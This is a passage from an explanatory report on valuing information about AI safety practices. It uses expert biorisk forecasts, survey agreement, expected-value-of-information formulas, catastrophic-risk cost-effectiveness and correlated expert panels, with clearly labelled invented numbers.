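For dangerous capabilities, the mitigations remove a little under half of the risk. That fraction is not a reliable value for the share of risk that a safety practice removes in the formula for B. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the mitigations short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different sets of policies. They also did not ask which mitigations will work, and they suggest a separate Delphi study on that question.

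Their results are more useful for estimating the baseline risk, which affects B, than for estimating p. A decider may still want to adjust the risk estimates downwards, because some of the experts nominated themselves and, as Saeri and colleagues note, specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a proven forecasting record do.

A narrower study comes closer to measuring the effect of particular safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises forecasts from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. (LLMs, or large language models, are the systems behind AI chatbots.) Both groups estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

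| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards included protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. Developers would also have to keep the most advanced models' weights private, and companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA would have to screen customers and orders.

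The fall from 1.25% to 0.4% gives an effect size, which neither agreement survey can provide. In this scenario, the safeguards remove about two-thirds of the total risk and nearly nine-tenths of the risk that AI added. Lowering the annual chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people by 0.85 percentage points saves at least 850 lives a year on average. A decider can compare that benefit with the cost of the safeguards.

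The figure applies to the whole package, so it isn't an estimate of what protection against jailbreaks would achieve without the screening of orders. It also depends on a scenario in which AI gives non-experts a great deal of help. Because the 1.25% and the 0.4% are separate medians, the difference between them may not match the effect any one expert expected.

### How accurate such forecasts have been

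The same participants made a large error about AI. Most expected that no model would match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 had matched such a team by April 2025.

In another study the experts erred in the opposite direction. The nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others could also use the language models of mid-2025. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks. Thirty were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, and the rest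 were experts in biosecurity or virology.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasts | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no statistically significant difference. Virologists, who knew the most about the laboratory work, made the least accurate forecasts. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small and the comparison between them is noisy.

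These studies tested forecasts of a danger, not forecasts of whether a safety practice works. Someone who overestimates how much a chatbot helps a novice may still be right about the value of screening DNA orders. But the errors were large and went both ways, so a decider can't correct for them by always adjusting expert estimates in the same direction. It is safer to keep p further from 0 and 1 than the experts' confidence suggests, and to include some proven forecasters in any panel.

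### From 98% agreement to a probability

In 2023, 50 of the 51 respondents agreed that labs should commission outside audits before deploying powerful models, and one disagreed. The 98% is the share of respondents who agreed. It doesn't measure how confident any of them were, so it doesn't imply that p = 0.98. If 100 experts each thought an audit had a 60% chance of working, all 100 might tick "agree", even though their average probability would be 60%.

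A respondent may also say an audit "should" be done while thinking it probably won't work, if they believe a low chance of success is enough to justify it. Near-unanimous support is therefore possible even if most people in the field expect audits to fail.

The 51 answers provide fewer than 51 independent pieces of evidence, because the respondents belonged to a small field and many of them worked for the same few companies. If one of them was wrong about audits, others were probably wrong for the same reason.

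Bayes' rule is a better way to use the result. The decider asks how much more often a practice that works would receive 98% support than a practice that doesn't. Consider two readers of the survey, one careful and one sceptical. The survey did have 50 practices, seven of which reached 98%, but the other numbers in this example are invented. Before looking at the results, both readers believe that 20 of the 50 practices would work if companies carried them out well, so each gives a well-run audit a 40% chance of working.

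The careful reader thinks experts are fairly good at recognising what works, and guesses that five of the seven most popular practices are among the 20 good ones. The sceptical reader guesses three. Seven practices drawn at random would include 2.8 good ones on average, so the sceptic treats the experts' seven favourites as barely better than a random selection.

Both readers see a 70% chance that this particular audit will be well run, and both consider a badly run audit worthless.

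| Invented example | Careful reader | Sceptical reader |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run audit works, before the survey | 40% | 40% |
| Good practices that reached 98% support | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Useless practices that reached 98% support | 2 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.75 | 1.125 |
| Well-run audit works, after the survey | 71% | 43% |
| Chance that the audit is well run | 70% | 70% |
| p | 50% | 30% |

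With a threshold of 40%, the careful reader should buy the audit and the sceptical reader should not. They disagree only about how readily experts endorse practices that don't work. Both have read the same survey, started from the same base rate and made the same allowance for poor execution.

The careful reader can point out that respondents in the published results distinguished between practices, with mean scores ranging from 0.4 to 1.9. A different survey a year later asked a different question and also put audits, risk assessments and incident reporting near the top. The sceptic can reply that the later survey took many of its measures from the earlier one, and that experts may prefer practices they have heard of. Schuett and colleagues suggest that audits of a company's governance may have scored lower than audits of its models (1.3 against 1.8) because fewer people knew about governance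 audits.

Neither survey shows which reading is right, because nobody knows which of the practices work. More informative survey questions or a record of what auditors find could narrow the disagreement. Until then, a developer can defend either number if it writes down the steps that led to it. A developer that finds both readings equally plausible should average the two numbers, which gives p = 40%. This is the adoption threshold, where buying the audit and releasing the model without it are equally good.

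## Calculating the most that information could be worth

For a developer at the 40% threshold, either choice could still turn out to be a mistake. Buying an audit that doesn't work wastes 40 units, and skipping one that works forgoes a net gain of 60. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average cost of such mistakes, and the developer should never pay a panel of experts more than that. (The numbers about audits are invented, as before.)

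### The formula for one practice

Suppose someone could tell the developer for certain whether the audit works. The developer would buy a working audit, for a gain of B − c, and skip a useless one, for a gain of zero. Before hearing the answer, it therefore expects to gain p(B − c). Without the answer, it has to settle for the larger of pB − c and zero. The difference is what the answer is worth:

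EVPI = p(B − c) − max(0, pB − c)

This assumes that B is larger than c. Otherwise even a working audit isn't worth buying, and the answer is worth nothing.

With p = 40%, B = 100 and c = 40, the EVPI is 0.4 × 60 − 0 = 24 units, or $24 million. The formula becomes simpler once the developer knows which way it leans:

- If p is above the threshold, the developer would buy the audit, and EVPI = (1 − p)c. This is the chance that the audit doesn't work times the money wasted on it.
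- If p is below the threshold, the developer would skip the audit, and EVPI = p(B − c). This is the chance that the audit works times the net benefit missed.

The EVPI is 20 for the careful reader of the 2023 survey (p = 50%) and 18 for the sceptical reader (p = 30%). As p rises from zero, the EVPI increases linearly until p reaches the threshold, c/B, then falls linearly to zero at p = 1. At the threshold, both expressions equal c(1 − c/B), which is the maximum EVPI.

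The table gives the EVPI for practices that are worth 100 units if they work.

| Cost c | Threshold | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Peak, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.96 |
| 20 | 20% | 4 | 16 | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| 40 | 40% | 3 | 12 | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| 80 | 80% | 1 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 16 |

In the column for p = 0.9, the developer is equally confident about every practice and should adopt them all. Yet perfect information is worth 40 times as much for the most expensive practice as for the cheapest, because adopting a useless practice would waste 80 units in the first case and only 2 in the second. The developer therefore has little to gain from checking the cheapest practice before adopting it, but a study of an expensive one can be justified at the same prior.

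At p = 0.5, the practices that cost 20 and 80 both have an EVPI of 10. The developer would adopt the first, at the risk of wasting 20 units, and reject the second, at the risk of missing a net gain of 20 units.

These amounts apply to one release. If the developer faces the same choice for five models, the 24 units become 120, provided that the answer stays the same and the developer learns nothing from the releases themselves. Health researchers do a similar calculation. In *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021) multiply the net benefit per person by the number of people the decision will affect now and in future. They add that this number is uncertain, so analysts should try several values. For AI audits, an answer about today's models may no longer hold two releases later, so counting many releases would be optimistic.

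### Ruling out a study early

Fenwick and colleagues' rule of stopping when research would cost more than the EVPI can also save work partway through a study. *A Pragmatic Bayesian Adaptive Trial Design Based on the Value of Information* includes a similar rule in its design for medical trials. At each interim analysis, the researchers first estimate what perfect information would still be worth after costs. If that is too little, they can stop the trial without calculating the value of data from more patients. The organiser of a Delphi study could run the same check between rounds.

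An even quicker check doesn't require a prior. In *Why shouldn't I collect more data?*, Holden, Akinlotan and colleagues (2024) proved that for decisions with two possible actions and two possible states of the world, like the audit example, information can't be worth more than half of the largest "utility gap", the difference between the two actions' payoffs in a given state. For the audit, the gaps are 60 if it works and 40 if it doesn't, so no study can be worth more than 30. Two people can therefore agree to reject a study that costs 35 even if they disagree completely about p.

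Managers in ecology usually believe that new data are critical and are surprised when the analysis assigns the data little value. Holden and colleagues simulated decisions with two actions and two states, and found that information was worth nothing half of the time, because one action was at least as good as the other in both states. When information was worth something, its value was typically low, though it tended to rise with the number of actions and states.

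The figure of one half shouldn't be applied to AI safety. If a computer draws the payoffs at random, the action that is better in one state has an even chance of being better in the other too. Real decisions aren't drawn at random, and people may never propose a survey about a practice that is clearly worth adopting or clearly not.

### Benefits that come in degrees

The partly working audit in the earlier example had a 30% chance of achieving nothing, a 40% chance of bringing 50 units and a 30% chance of bringing 100. At a cost of 40, its EVPI is 12 units, compared with 20 for the all-or-nothing audit with the same average benefit. An audit that brings 50 units is still worth buying, so the developer regrets the purchase only if the audit achieves nothing. That has a 30% chance of happening and would lose the developer 40 units, so the EVPI is 0.3 × 40 = 12.

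In the version with a 20% chance of no effect and a 10% chance of 50 units of harm, a harmful audit leaves the developer 90 units worse off in total. The possibility of harm makes it more valuable to learn about the audit, raising the EVPI to 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 90 = 17.

A developer may prefer to state a best guess for the net benefit (benefit minus cost) and a margin of error instead of listing outcomes. If its belief follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the best guess is the mean m, and the standard deviation s measures the spread. The developer then thinks there is about a two-thirds chance that the true net benefit is within s of m.

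The reasoning is the same as before. With perfect information, the developer adopts only when the net benefit is positive, which yields m·F(m/s) + s·f(m/s) on average. Without it, the developer gets the larger of m and zero. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives

EVPI = s·f(m/s) − |m|·F(−|m|/s)

Here f is the standard normal density, the height of a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. F is the cumulative distribution, the probability that a draw from that curve falls below a given value. |m| is the size of m without its sign. F(−|m|/s) is therefore the probability that the developer's current preference is wrong.

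Suppose m = 10 and s = 20. Then f(0.5) is 0.352 and F(−0.5) is 0.309, so the EVPI is 20 × 0.352 − 10 × 0.309, or about 4.0. This equals the 31% chance that adopting the practice would lose money, multiplied by the average loss in those cases, about 12.8 units. If m is 30 instead, the chance of a loss drops to 7% and the EVPI to 0.6.

| Best guess | s = 10 | s = 20 | s = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 16.0 |
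| m = 10 or −10 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 11.5 |
| m = 30 or −30 | less than 0.01 | 0.6 | 5.2 |

The top row is always about 0.4 times s, and this is the most that information can be worth for a given spread.

The average loss in this formula is called the unit normal loss integral. *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions* (Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023) traces it to Raiffa and Schlaifer's work in the 1960s. *Efficient Estimation of the Value of Information in Monte Carlo Models* (Chávez and Henrion, 2013) applies the same idea to models with many uncertain inputs. It takes the difference in value between the options that appear best and second best, and adds up the losses in the part of that difference's distribution where the second option is really better. If the inputs are normally distributed and the model is roughly linear, the difference is roughly normal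 too.

A bell curve is a poor model of net benefit for practices that guard against rare disasters. Suppose a practice costs 40 units and has a 2% chance of producing a benefit of 5,000. Its net benefit has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 700, so the normal formula gives an EVPI of about 250, but the correct figure is 0.98 × 40, or 39.2. The formula overshoots because a bell curve that wide includes losses of hundreds of units, while this practice can never lose more than the 40 it costs. For the audit that partly works, which has a standard deviation of about 39, the formula is close enough for most purposes, giving 11 when the exact answer is 12.

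### Uncertainty and stakes

Greater uncertainty and higher stakes sometimes make information worth more, but not reliably. *The Determinants of Information Value* (Hilton, 1981) brought together the general results on this subject. Some features of the information source affect the information's value in a consistent direction, but features of the decision and of the person making it do not.

A developer is most uncertain whether a practice works when p is 50%. But for a practice that costs 20, perfect information is worth only 10 at p = 50%, compared with 16 at p = 20%. The decision is easier at 50%, despite the greater uncertainty, because 50% is well above the threshold of 20%.

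The belief is more accurate when uncertainty means the spread of the net benefit around a fixed average. In the table of normal priors, every row increases from left to right. With two options and a risk-neutral decider, a wider spread around the same average never lowers the EVPI, but it may not raise it. If an audit costs 40 and its benefit is certain to be between 60 and 140, the developer should buy it whatever the exact benefit, so the EVPI is zero, as it would be if the benefit were known to be 100.

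The belief that higher stakes make information more valuable holds if every payoff grows in the same proportion. *Making Information More Valuable* (Whitmeyer, 2022) proves that multiplying all payoffs by a number greater than one makes any information at least as valuable. If B and c both double, the most that information could be worth rises from 24 units to 48.

In AI safety, though, people who say the stakes are high usually mean that the disaster would be enormous, which raises B but not c. Suppose p is 50% and the audit costs $40 million. If a working audit is worth $100 million, the EVPI is $20 million. If it reduces the risk of extinction and is worth $34 billion, as in the earlier example, the EVPI is still $20 million. The developer would buy the audit in both cases, so perfect information would only save it the $40 million fee if the audit doesn't work, which has a 50% chance.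 A bigger disaster therefore strengthens the case for buying the audit but doesn't justify spending more to find out whether it works.

That changes if the practice can backfire. Suppose the audit has a 90% chance of working and a 10% chance of giving false reassurance, which does half as much harm as a working audit does good. With B at $100 million, the EVPI is 0.1 × ($40 million + $50 million), or $9 million. With B at $34 billion, the possible harm is $17 billion and the EVPI is about $1.7 billion. So before arguing that high stakes call for more research, a decider should ask whether the practice could make the disaster more likely or could only waste money.

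Raising the cost can also either raise or lower the EVPI. With p = 50% and B = 100, the EVPI is 1 at c = 2, 10 at c = 20 and 20 at c = 40, but falls back to 10 at c = 80. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* (Delquié, 2008) shows that, under quite broad conditions, information is worth most when the decider is indifferent between the options, and less as the preference for one of them gets stronger. Changing anything that affects the strength of that preference, such as the cost, can therefore make information more valuable up to a point and less valuable beyond it.

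This also explains why, as Whitmeyer finds, making a decider more risk-averse can raise or lower the value of information. Suppose a developer becomes more afraid of disasters and therefore more willing to buy audits. If it was undecided before, it now has a clear preference and a study is worth less to it, but if it was firmly against audits, it may now be undecided and a study may be worth more.

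### Adding and removing options

Adding an option can make information more or less valuable, depending on the option. Whitmeyer illustrates this with a doctor treating an injured hand, which may be sprained, broken, or broken with the bone out of place. At first the doctor can only put it in a cast or leave it alone. Adding surgery, which is worthwhile only if the doctor is confident that the bone is out of place, never makes information less valuable. Adding stretching exercises, a compromise for a doctor who isn't sure, can make it less valuable. A test that shifts the doctor's opinion only slightly may then be worthless, because the exercises remain the best choice whatever the result.

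The short audit from the earlier example is a compromise of this kind. It costs 10, is worth 40 if it works, and is the best choice when p is between 25% and 50%. At p = 40%, the developer can expect a gain of 6 from it without learning anything more, so the EVPI falls from 24 to 18. Weak evidence loses even more of its value, because it now changes the developer's choice only if it moves p below 25% or above 50%. When the only alternative was no audit, any evidence could have changed the choice of a developer at exactly 40%.

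Adding a more ambitious option can instead raise the EVPI. Suppose the developer could host a team of auditors for several months, at a cost of 80, for a benefit of 150 if auditing works. This programme beats the ordinary audit only when p is above 80%. Adding it to the original options raises the EVPI at p = 40% from 24 to 28, because a developer who learned that auditing works would now choose the larger programme.

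*Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility (2025)* confirms that adding options to a list has no systematic effect on the value of information. It finds that the value consistently increases only if a second decision is added alongside the first and their payoffs are summed. If the same study of auditors' skill would also help the developer decide whether to commission a review of its governance, the study is worth at least as much as it was for the first decision alone.

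Taking options away usually reduces the value of information. If a law requires every developer to commission an audit, learning whether audits work can no longer improve a developer's decision about commissioning one. A legislature considering such a law can still benefit from learning this, and its EVPI covers all the companies the law would bind.

### Barrett's method for catastrophic risks

All these calculations measure B and c in the same units. For a catastrophe, that means putting a price on lives, and published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe range from $10 billion to infinity. In *Value of GCR Information* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), Barrett (2017) avoids this by ranking options by cost-effectiveness, meaning how much each one lowers the annual probability of a global catastrophe per dollar spent. The decider chooses the most cost-effective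 option.

Research can help the decider find a better ratio, but it also adds to the bill. Barrett looks for the research budget at which the two effects cancel out. Let R be the reduction in the probability of catastrophe and C the cost of the chosen option, with labels for the choice made before and after the research. The break-even budget w satisfies

R(before) / C(before) = R(after) / (C(after) + w)

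Solving for w and averaging over everything the research might show gives Barrett's version of the EVPI:

EVPI = average of [C(before) × R(after) / R(before) − C(after)]

For example, suppose the decider would have spent $10 million to lower the risk by two in a million, and research reveals another option that lowers it by three in a million for the same price. The decider could have paid up to 10 × 3/2 − 10 = $5 million for that research and still got as much risk reduction per dollar as the first option offered.

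Barrett uses simple models of asteroids, comets and nuclear war, in which two measures are available, only to show how the method works. Space agencies have already found most of the large asteroids that are easy to see, and Barrett puts the chance of a strike by one of the rest at roughly 1 in 2 million a year. Dark comets are harder to detect, and the chance of a strike by one ranges from zero to about 1 in 75,000, before a further allowance for error. For nuclear war on a catastrophic scale, the range is from zero to 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 10,000 the most likely value.

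| Measure | Cost | Share of each risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking and redirecting asteroids | $7.5 billion | 10–90% for visible asteroids, none for comets or nuclear war |
| A year's food for everyone on Earth | $1.8 trillion | 10–90% for all three |

If the analysis leaves out nuclear war, asteroid tracking buys about 20 times as much safety per dollar as the food stockpile. It has a 99.9% chance of being the better measure, and perfect information is worth $400 million. If the analysis includes nuclear war, the stockpile does better on average because it also protects against a nuclear winter. It then has an 80% chance of being the better measure, and perfect information is worth $2 billion. An analyst who compares AI safety practices on one danger and ignores the others they reduce could likewise recommend the wrong practice and underestimate the value of information.

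The $400 million is surprisingly high for a choice that is 99.9% settled. Barrett ran 10,000 simulations, so the stockpile was the better choice in only about ten of them. If those ten account for the whole value, each contributed about $400 billion on average, and a slightly different handful of simulations could have produced a very different total. The contributions can be this large because Barrett assumes that budgets are not a constraint. When a $1.8 trillion stockpile turns out to be 22% more cost-effective than tracking, the formula values the discovery at about $400 billion. A space agency with $10 billion to spend could not buy the stockpile, so the discovery would be worth nothing to it.

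A developer also can't use Barrett's method to decide whether to adopt a single practice. Doing nothing has a cost-effectiveness of zero, so any practice that reduces the risk even slightly scores higher, however much it costs. To get a useful answer, the developer would have to set a minimum acceptable reduction in risk per dollar, which amounts to putting a price on the catastrophe after all. The method is better suited to choosing among several practices once a developer has decided to spend money on safety.

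### Can research be worth paying for if the best option stays the same?

Barrett writes that, under the formula, research can have positive value even when the best option is expected to stay the same, as long as the research is cheap enough and reduces uncertainty enough. This conflicts with the usual account, in which information has no value for a decision it can't change.

A small example suggests that the usual account is right. Suppose the best measure costs $10 million and the decider expects it to lower the risk by two in a million. Research will show that the true reduction is either one or three in a million, with equal probability, and the measure will remain far better than any other in either case. Barrett's formula gives 10 × 3/2 − 10 = +$5 million if the answer is three and 10 × 1/2 − 10 = −$5 million if it is one, so the average is zero. An answer of three makes the measure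 look like a better bargain, but the decider was going to buy it anyway and must also allow for an answer of one.

The two always cancel if the decider's beliefs are consistent. Chávez and Henrion state the rule of probability that the average of the estimates someone might hold after seeing the evidence equals their current estimate. So nobody can expect research to make a measure look better on average.

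The formula can seem to give a positive answer because of a step in its derivation. Barrett moves averages in and out of fractions on the grounds that the operations are linear, but division isn't, so the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. In the example, suppose an analyst drew the "before" and "after" reductions independently, with each equally likely to be one or three in a million. The ratio of after to before would be 1, 1, 3 or 1/3, which averages 1.33. The formula would then value the research at $3.3 million, even though the research couldn't change anything.

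Research that leaves the ranking of the options unchanged may still affect how much the decider spends, how soon it starts or whether it also funds the second-best option. These are decisions too, and the analyst should add them to the list of options so that the calculation includes them. For example, a developer that is certain to commission some kind of audit might still pay to learn whether ten days is long enough.

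Better estimates can also be useful to people who aren't choosing between policies. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues treat reporting an estimate as a decision and measure the value of information by how much it reduces the estimate's variance, a measure of uncertainty. That helps a research team decide which quantity to study next, but a developer can't directly compare a reduction in variance with the price of a survey.

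## Estimating what a panel of experts would add

Perfect information about the audit is worth 24 units, or $24 million, to a developer at the 40% threshold. A real panel of experts sometimes endorses useless practices and rejects good ones, so its answer is worth less. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) allows for those mistakes. (The numbers for the developer's practices and panels are invented, as before.)

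### The calculation step by step

Suppose a practice costs c = 60, brings B = 100 if it works, and has a 50% chance of working. The adoption threshold is 60%, so the developer would not adopt the practice without learning more. The developer could first ask a panel, which it expects to say "works" 80% of the time if the practice works and 30% of the time if it doesn't.

1. List the possible answers. Here there are two, "works" and "doesn't work".
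2. Find the probability of each answer. The panel says "works" with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 55%, and "doesn't work" with probability 45%.
3. Update p for each answer. After "works", p rises to 0.40/0.55, or 73%. After "doesn't work", it falls to 0.10/0.45, or 22%.
4. Choose again. At 73% the developer adopts the practice and expects to gain 72.7 − 60 = 12.7 units. At 22% it doesn't adopt, and gains nothing.
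5. Average the results: 0.55 × 12.7 + 0.45 × 0 = 7 units.
6. Subtract what the developer would have expected without the panel, which is zero here. The EVSI is 7.
7. Subtract the panel's cost. If anything is left, the panel is worth hiring.

Perfect information would be worth 20 units in this case. The panel's advice is worth 13 units less because the panel can make two kinds of mistake. There is a 10% chance that the practice works and the panel rejects it, which forgoes 40 units, an average loss of 4. There is a 15% chance that the practice is useless and the panel endorses it, which wastes 60 units, an average loss of 9.

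The same panel is worth much less to a developer who is already 90% confident.

| Cost c | p before | Choice without the panel | If the panel says "works" | If it says "doesn't work" | EVSI | EVPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50% | don't adopt | 73%, adopt | 22%, don't adopt | 7 | 20 |
| 80 | 90% | adopt | 96%, adopt | 72%, don't adopt | 2 | 8 |
| 20 | 90% | adopt | 96%, adopt | 72%, adopt | 0 | 2 |

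In the second row, the developer would adopt the practice without a panel, for an expected gain of 10. With the panel, it adopts only after a favourable answer, which has a 75% chance and raises the expected gain to 16. The expected gain with the panel is therefore 12, so the panel adds 2. In the third row, even a negative answer leaves p at 72%, far above the 20% threshold. The developer would adopt the practice whatever the panel says, so it should not pay for one.

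A quick way to rule out a panel is to find the range of priors for which its answer could change the choice. For this panel and B = 100, the ranges are:

| Cost c | Threshold | The panel can change the choice if p is between |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 9% and 47% |
| 40 | 40% | 20% and 70% |
| 60 | 60% | 36% and 84% |
| 80 | 80% | 60% and 93% |

### How good does the developer think the panel is?

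The least certain inputs are the 80% and the 30%. If the panel endorsed useless practices 50% of the time instead of 30%, its value in the first case would fall from 7 units to 1, and at 60% it would be worth nothing. How often experts endorse a useless practice depends partly on how the organiser words the question.

The careful and sceptical readers of the 2023 survey would therefore also disagree about the value of a new panel on the audit that costs 40. The careful reader starts at p = 50% and, if they accept the 80% and 30% endorsement rates, should value the panel at 8 units. The sceptical reader starts at 30% and thinks experts endorse useless practices almost as often as good ones, say 71% of the time compared with 80%. An endorsement would raise this reader's p to only 33%, which is below the 40% threshold, so the panel is worth nothing to them and can't settle the two readers' disagreement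 about whether expert endorsements are good evidence.

The panel's cost includes any delay it causes. At the 1.5 units a day from the earlier example, delaying a release by five days would cost 7.5 units, more than the panel is worth in any of the three cases. A developer can avoid most of that cost by consulting the experts while the model is still in training.

### Why 51 experts can count as three

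In the first case, one panel is worth 7 units. A second panel that was just as accurate and made its mistakes independently would add only 3.1, for a total of 10.1. A second panel that always gave the same answer as the first would add nothing. Most real experts fall somewhere between, because they read the same papers and work with the same people.

One can think of an expert's error as having a private part and a part that everyone on the panel shares. Averaging the answers shrinks the private part, because some experts guess too high and others too low. It leaves the shared part alone. Let σ² be the variance of one expert's error (the square of its standard deviation), and let r be the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of n experts then has an error variance of

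σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first doesn't. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* describes the first term as a constant price that a group pays for correlation, however many experts join, as *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) shows for experts of similar skill. Setting the whole expression equal to σ² divided by a number of independent experts gives the effective number of experts:

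effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.3, 10 experts count as 2.7 independent experts, and 51 count as 3.2. A panel of any size can count as no more than 1/r, or 3.3. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) called such upper bounds "remarkably low". They also found that the value of each additional source can fall rapidly as sources are added, and that even a very large group can be worth much less than perfect information.

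To put a price on this, suppose the developer has a normal prior for a practice's net benefit, with a mean of m = 10 and a standard deviation of s = 20. Each expert estimates the net benefit with an error of 40. The EVSI has the same formula as the EVPI for a normal prior, except that a smaller spread, s′, replaces s:

s′ = s² / √(s² + e²)

Here e is the standard deviation of the error in the panel's average, and s′ is the spread of the best guesses the developer might hold after seeing the evidence. Chávez and Henrion use this method for partial information. The spread s′ would be zero if the panel were useless, because the developer's best guess wouldn't change, and would equal s if the panel were perfect, because the best guess would move to the true value.

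For 51 experts with r = 0.3, e is 40/√3.19, or 22.4, and s′ is 13.3. The EVSI is then about 1.7 units.

| Experts | Effective number at r = 0.3 | EVSI at r = 0.3 | EVSI if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 51 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| No limit | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 |

Going from 10 correlated experts to 51 adds about $180,000 of value, so the extra 41 people are worth recruiting only if they cost less than about $4,500 each. If the developer has already taken account of one survey of 51 people, surveying 51 more from the same field raises the effective number of independent experts from 3.19 to 3.26, which is worth about $25,000, or less than $500 per person.

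It is much better to look for people who make different mistakes. Five experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 count as 3.6 independent experts, more than any number of experts with a correlation of 0.3. If, instead of 51 more AI specialists, the developer asked ten aviation safety inspectors whose errors were correlated at 0.3 with one another but not at all with those of the AI specialists, the effective number would rise from 3.2 to 5.9. Zero correlation between the groups is optimistic, and the inspectors may be less accurate about AI. But they could be considerably less accurate and still add more than the 51 specialists would.

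*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range of r for members of human forecasting crowds. The value might be higher for AI safety specialists because they come from a small field. To estimate r for them, an organiser needs to measure how far their errors coincide on questions with known answers. Their agreement alone doesn't reveal r, because experts also agree when they are all right.

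### Ways of running a panel

The developer also has to choose how to collect and combine the experts' answers. Four methods are common.

| Method | How the group reaches an estimate | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and revise | Little time per round, but weeks or months overall |
| Cooke's method | Experts also answer test questions, and the organiser gives more weight to those who do well | Suitable test questions with known answers |
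| SHELF | Experts make private judgements, then a facilitator helps them agree on one probability distribution | A trained facilitator and a joint workshop |
| IDEA | Experts estimate privately, discuss, estimate privately again, and the organiser averages the second estimates | Up to a month of part-time work in one AI application |

In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a facilitator asks the group what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. IDEA ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate") is a modified form of Delphi.

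Delphi suits large groups. The study by Saeri, Graham and colleagues took 272 experts through three rounds in about three months. The other methods use fewer experts and require more work from each. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues used IDEA to estimate how much AI helps cyberattackers. They broke an attack into steps and asked experts how likely each step was to succeed if the attacker had an AI model able to solve a particular test problem. Experts gave their lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. Superforecasters joined the discussions to question the experts' reasoning.

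One such risk model can contain dozens of quantities, and the experts estimate each one for about five levels of AI ability, so the process takes up to a month. To save time, Murray and colleagues didn't ask how much AI raises a probability that was already above 85% without AI, since it had little room to rise.

The median respondent to the 2023 survey of safety practices needed 11 minutes, so all 51 people together spent only about nine hours. If five experts each worked 80 hours on an IDEA panel at $200 an hour, their fees would be $80,000, or 0.08 units, which is about 1% of an EVSI of 7. The fees probably matter less than the other work those experts could have done in that time. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop on AI risk modelling said that few people know both a risk domain and AI well enough to give meaningful estimates, and those few are likely to be doing other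 safety work.

### Do the structured methods give better answers?

Evidence from AI safety is thin, and some of it measures agreement instead of accuracy. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), AI safety researchers rated research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. Discussing the proposals and keeping only the judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about together raised estimated agreement from 53% to 68%. The study compared each researcher with members of a different pair, so the increase doesn't just reflect partners persuading each other. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose because someone had misread a proposal, which discussion can correct.

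Discussion can also make experts' errors more alike. Suppose that it reduces each expert's error from 40 to 30 but raises the correlation between their errors from 0.3 to 0.5. With ten experts, the error of the average falls only from 24 to 22, an improvement of less than 10%, even though each expert's error has fallen by 25%. This is a good reason to collect private estimates first, as IDEA and SHELF do, so that the organiser can see how much the experts differed before they influenced one another.

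Murray and colleagues tested whether one cybersecurity expert was paying attention when reviewing twelve probability estimates. They secretly replaced three of the estimates, and the reasoning behind them, with false ones. The expert objected to all three. This shows that the expert could spot planted errors, but not that the other nine estimates were right.

Cooke's method is the only one of the four that includes a test of the experts' accuracy. Experts give ranges for quantities the organiser already knows, and they get more weight if their ranges are narrow and contain the true value about as often as they should. If the test is short, nearly all the weight can go to one expert, even one who did badly. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) examines a panel on political violence in which all 15 experts scored below 0.001 for calibration,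 on a scale where 1 is best. The method still gave 98.2% of the weight to one of them.

The test questions can also be correlated. In the same paper, sets of 18 to 21 questions contained about as much information as 8 to 15 independent ones. Allowing for this changed the weights and kept one expert whom the usual score would have rejected, but the same experts still dominated and the political violence panel still didn't look well calibrated.

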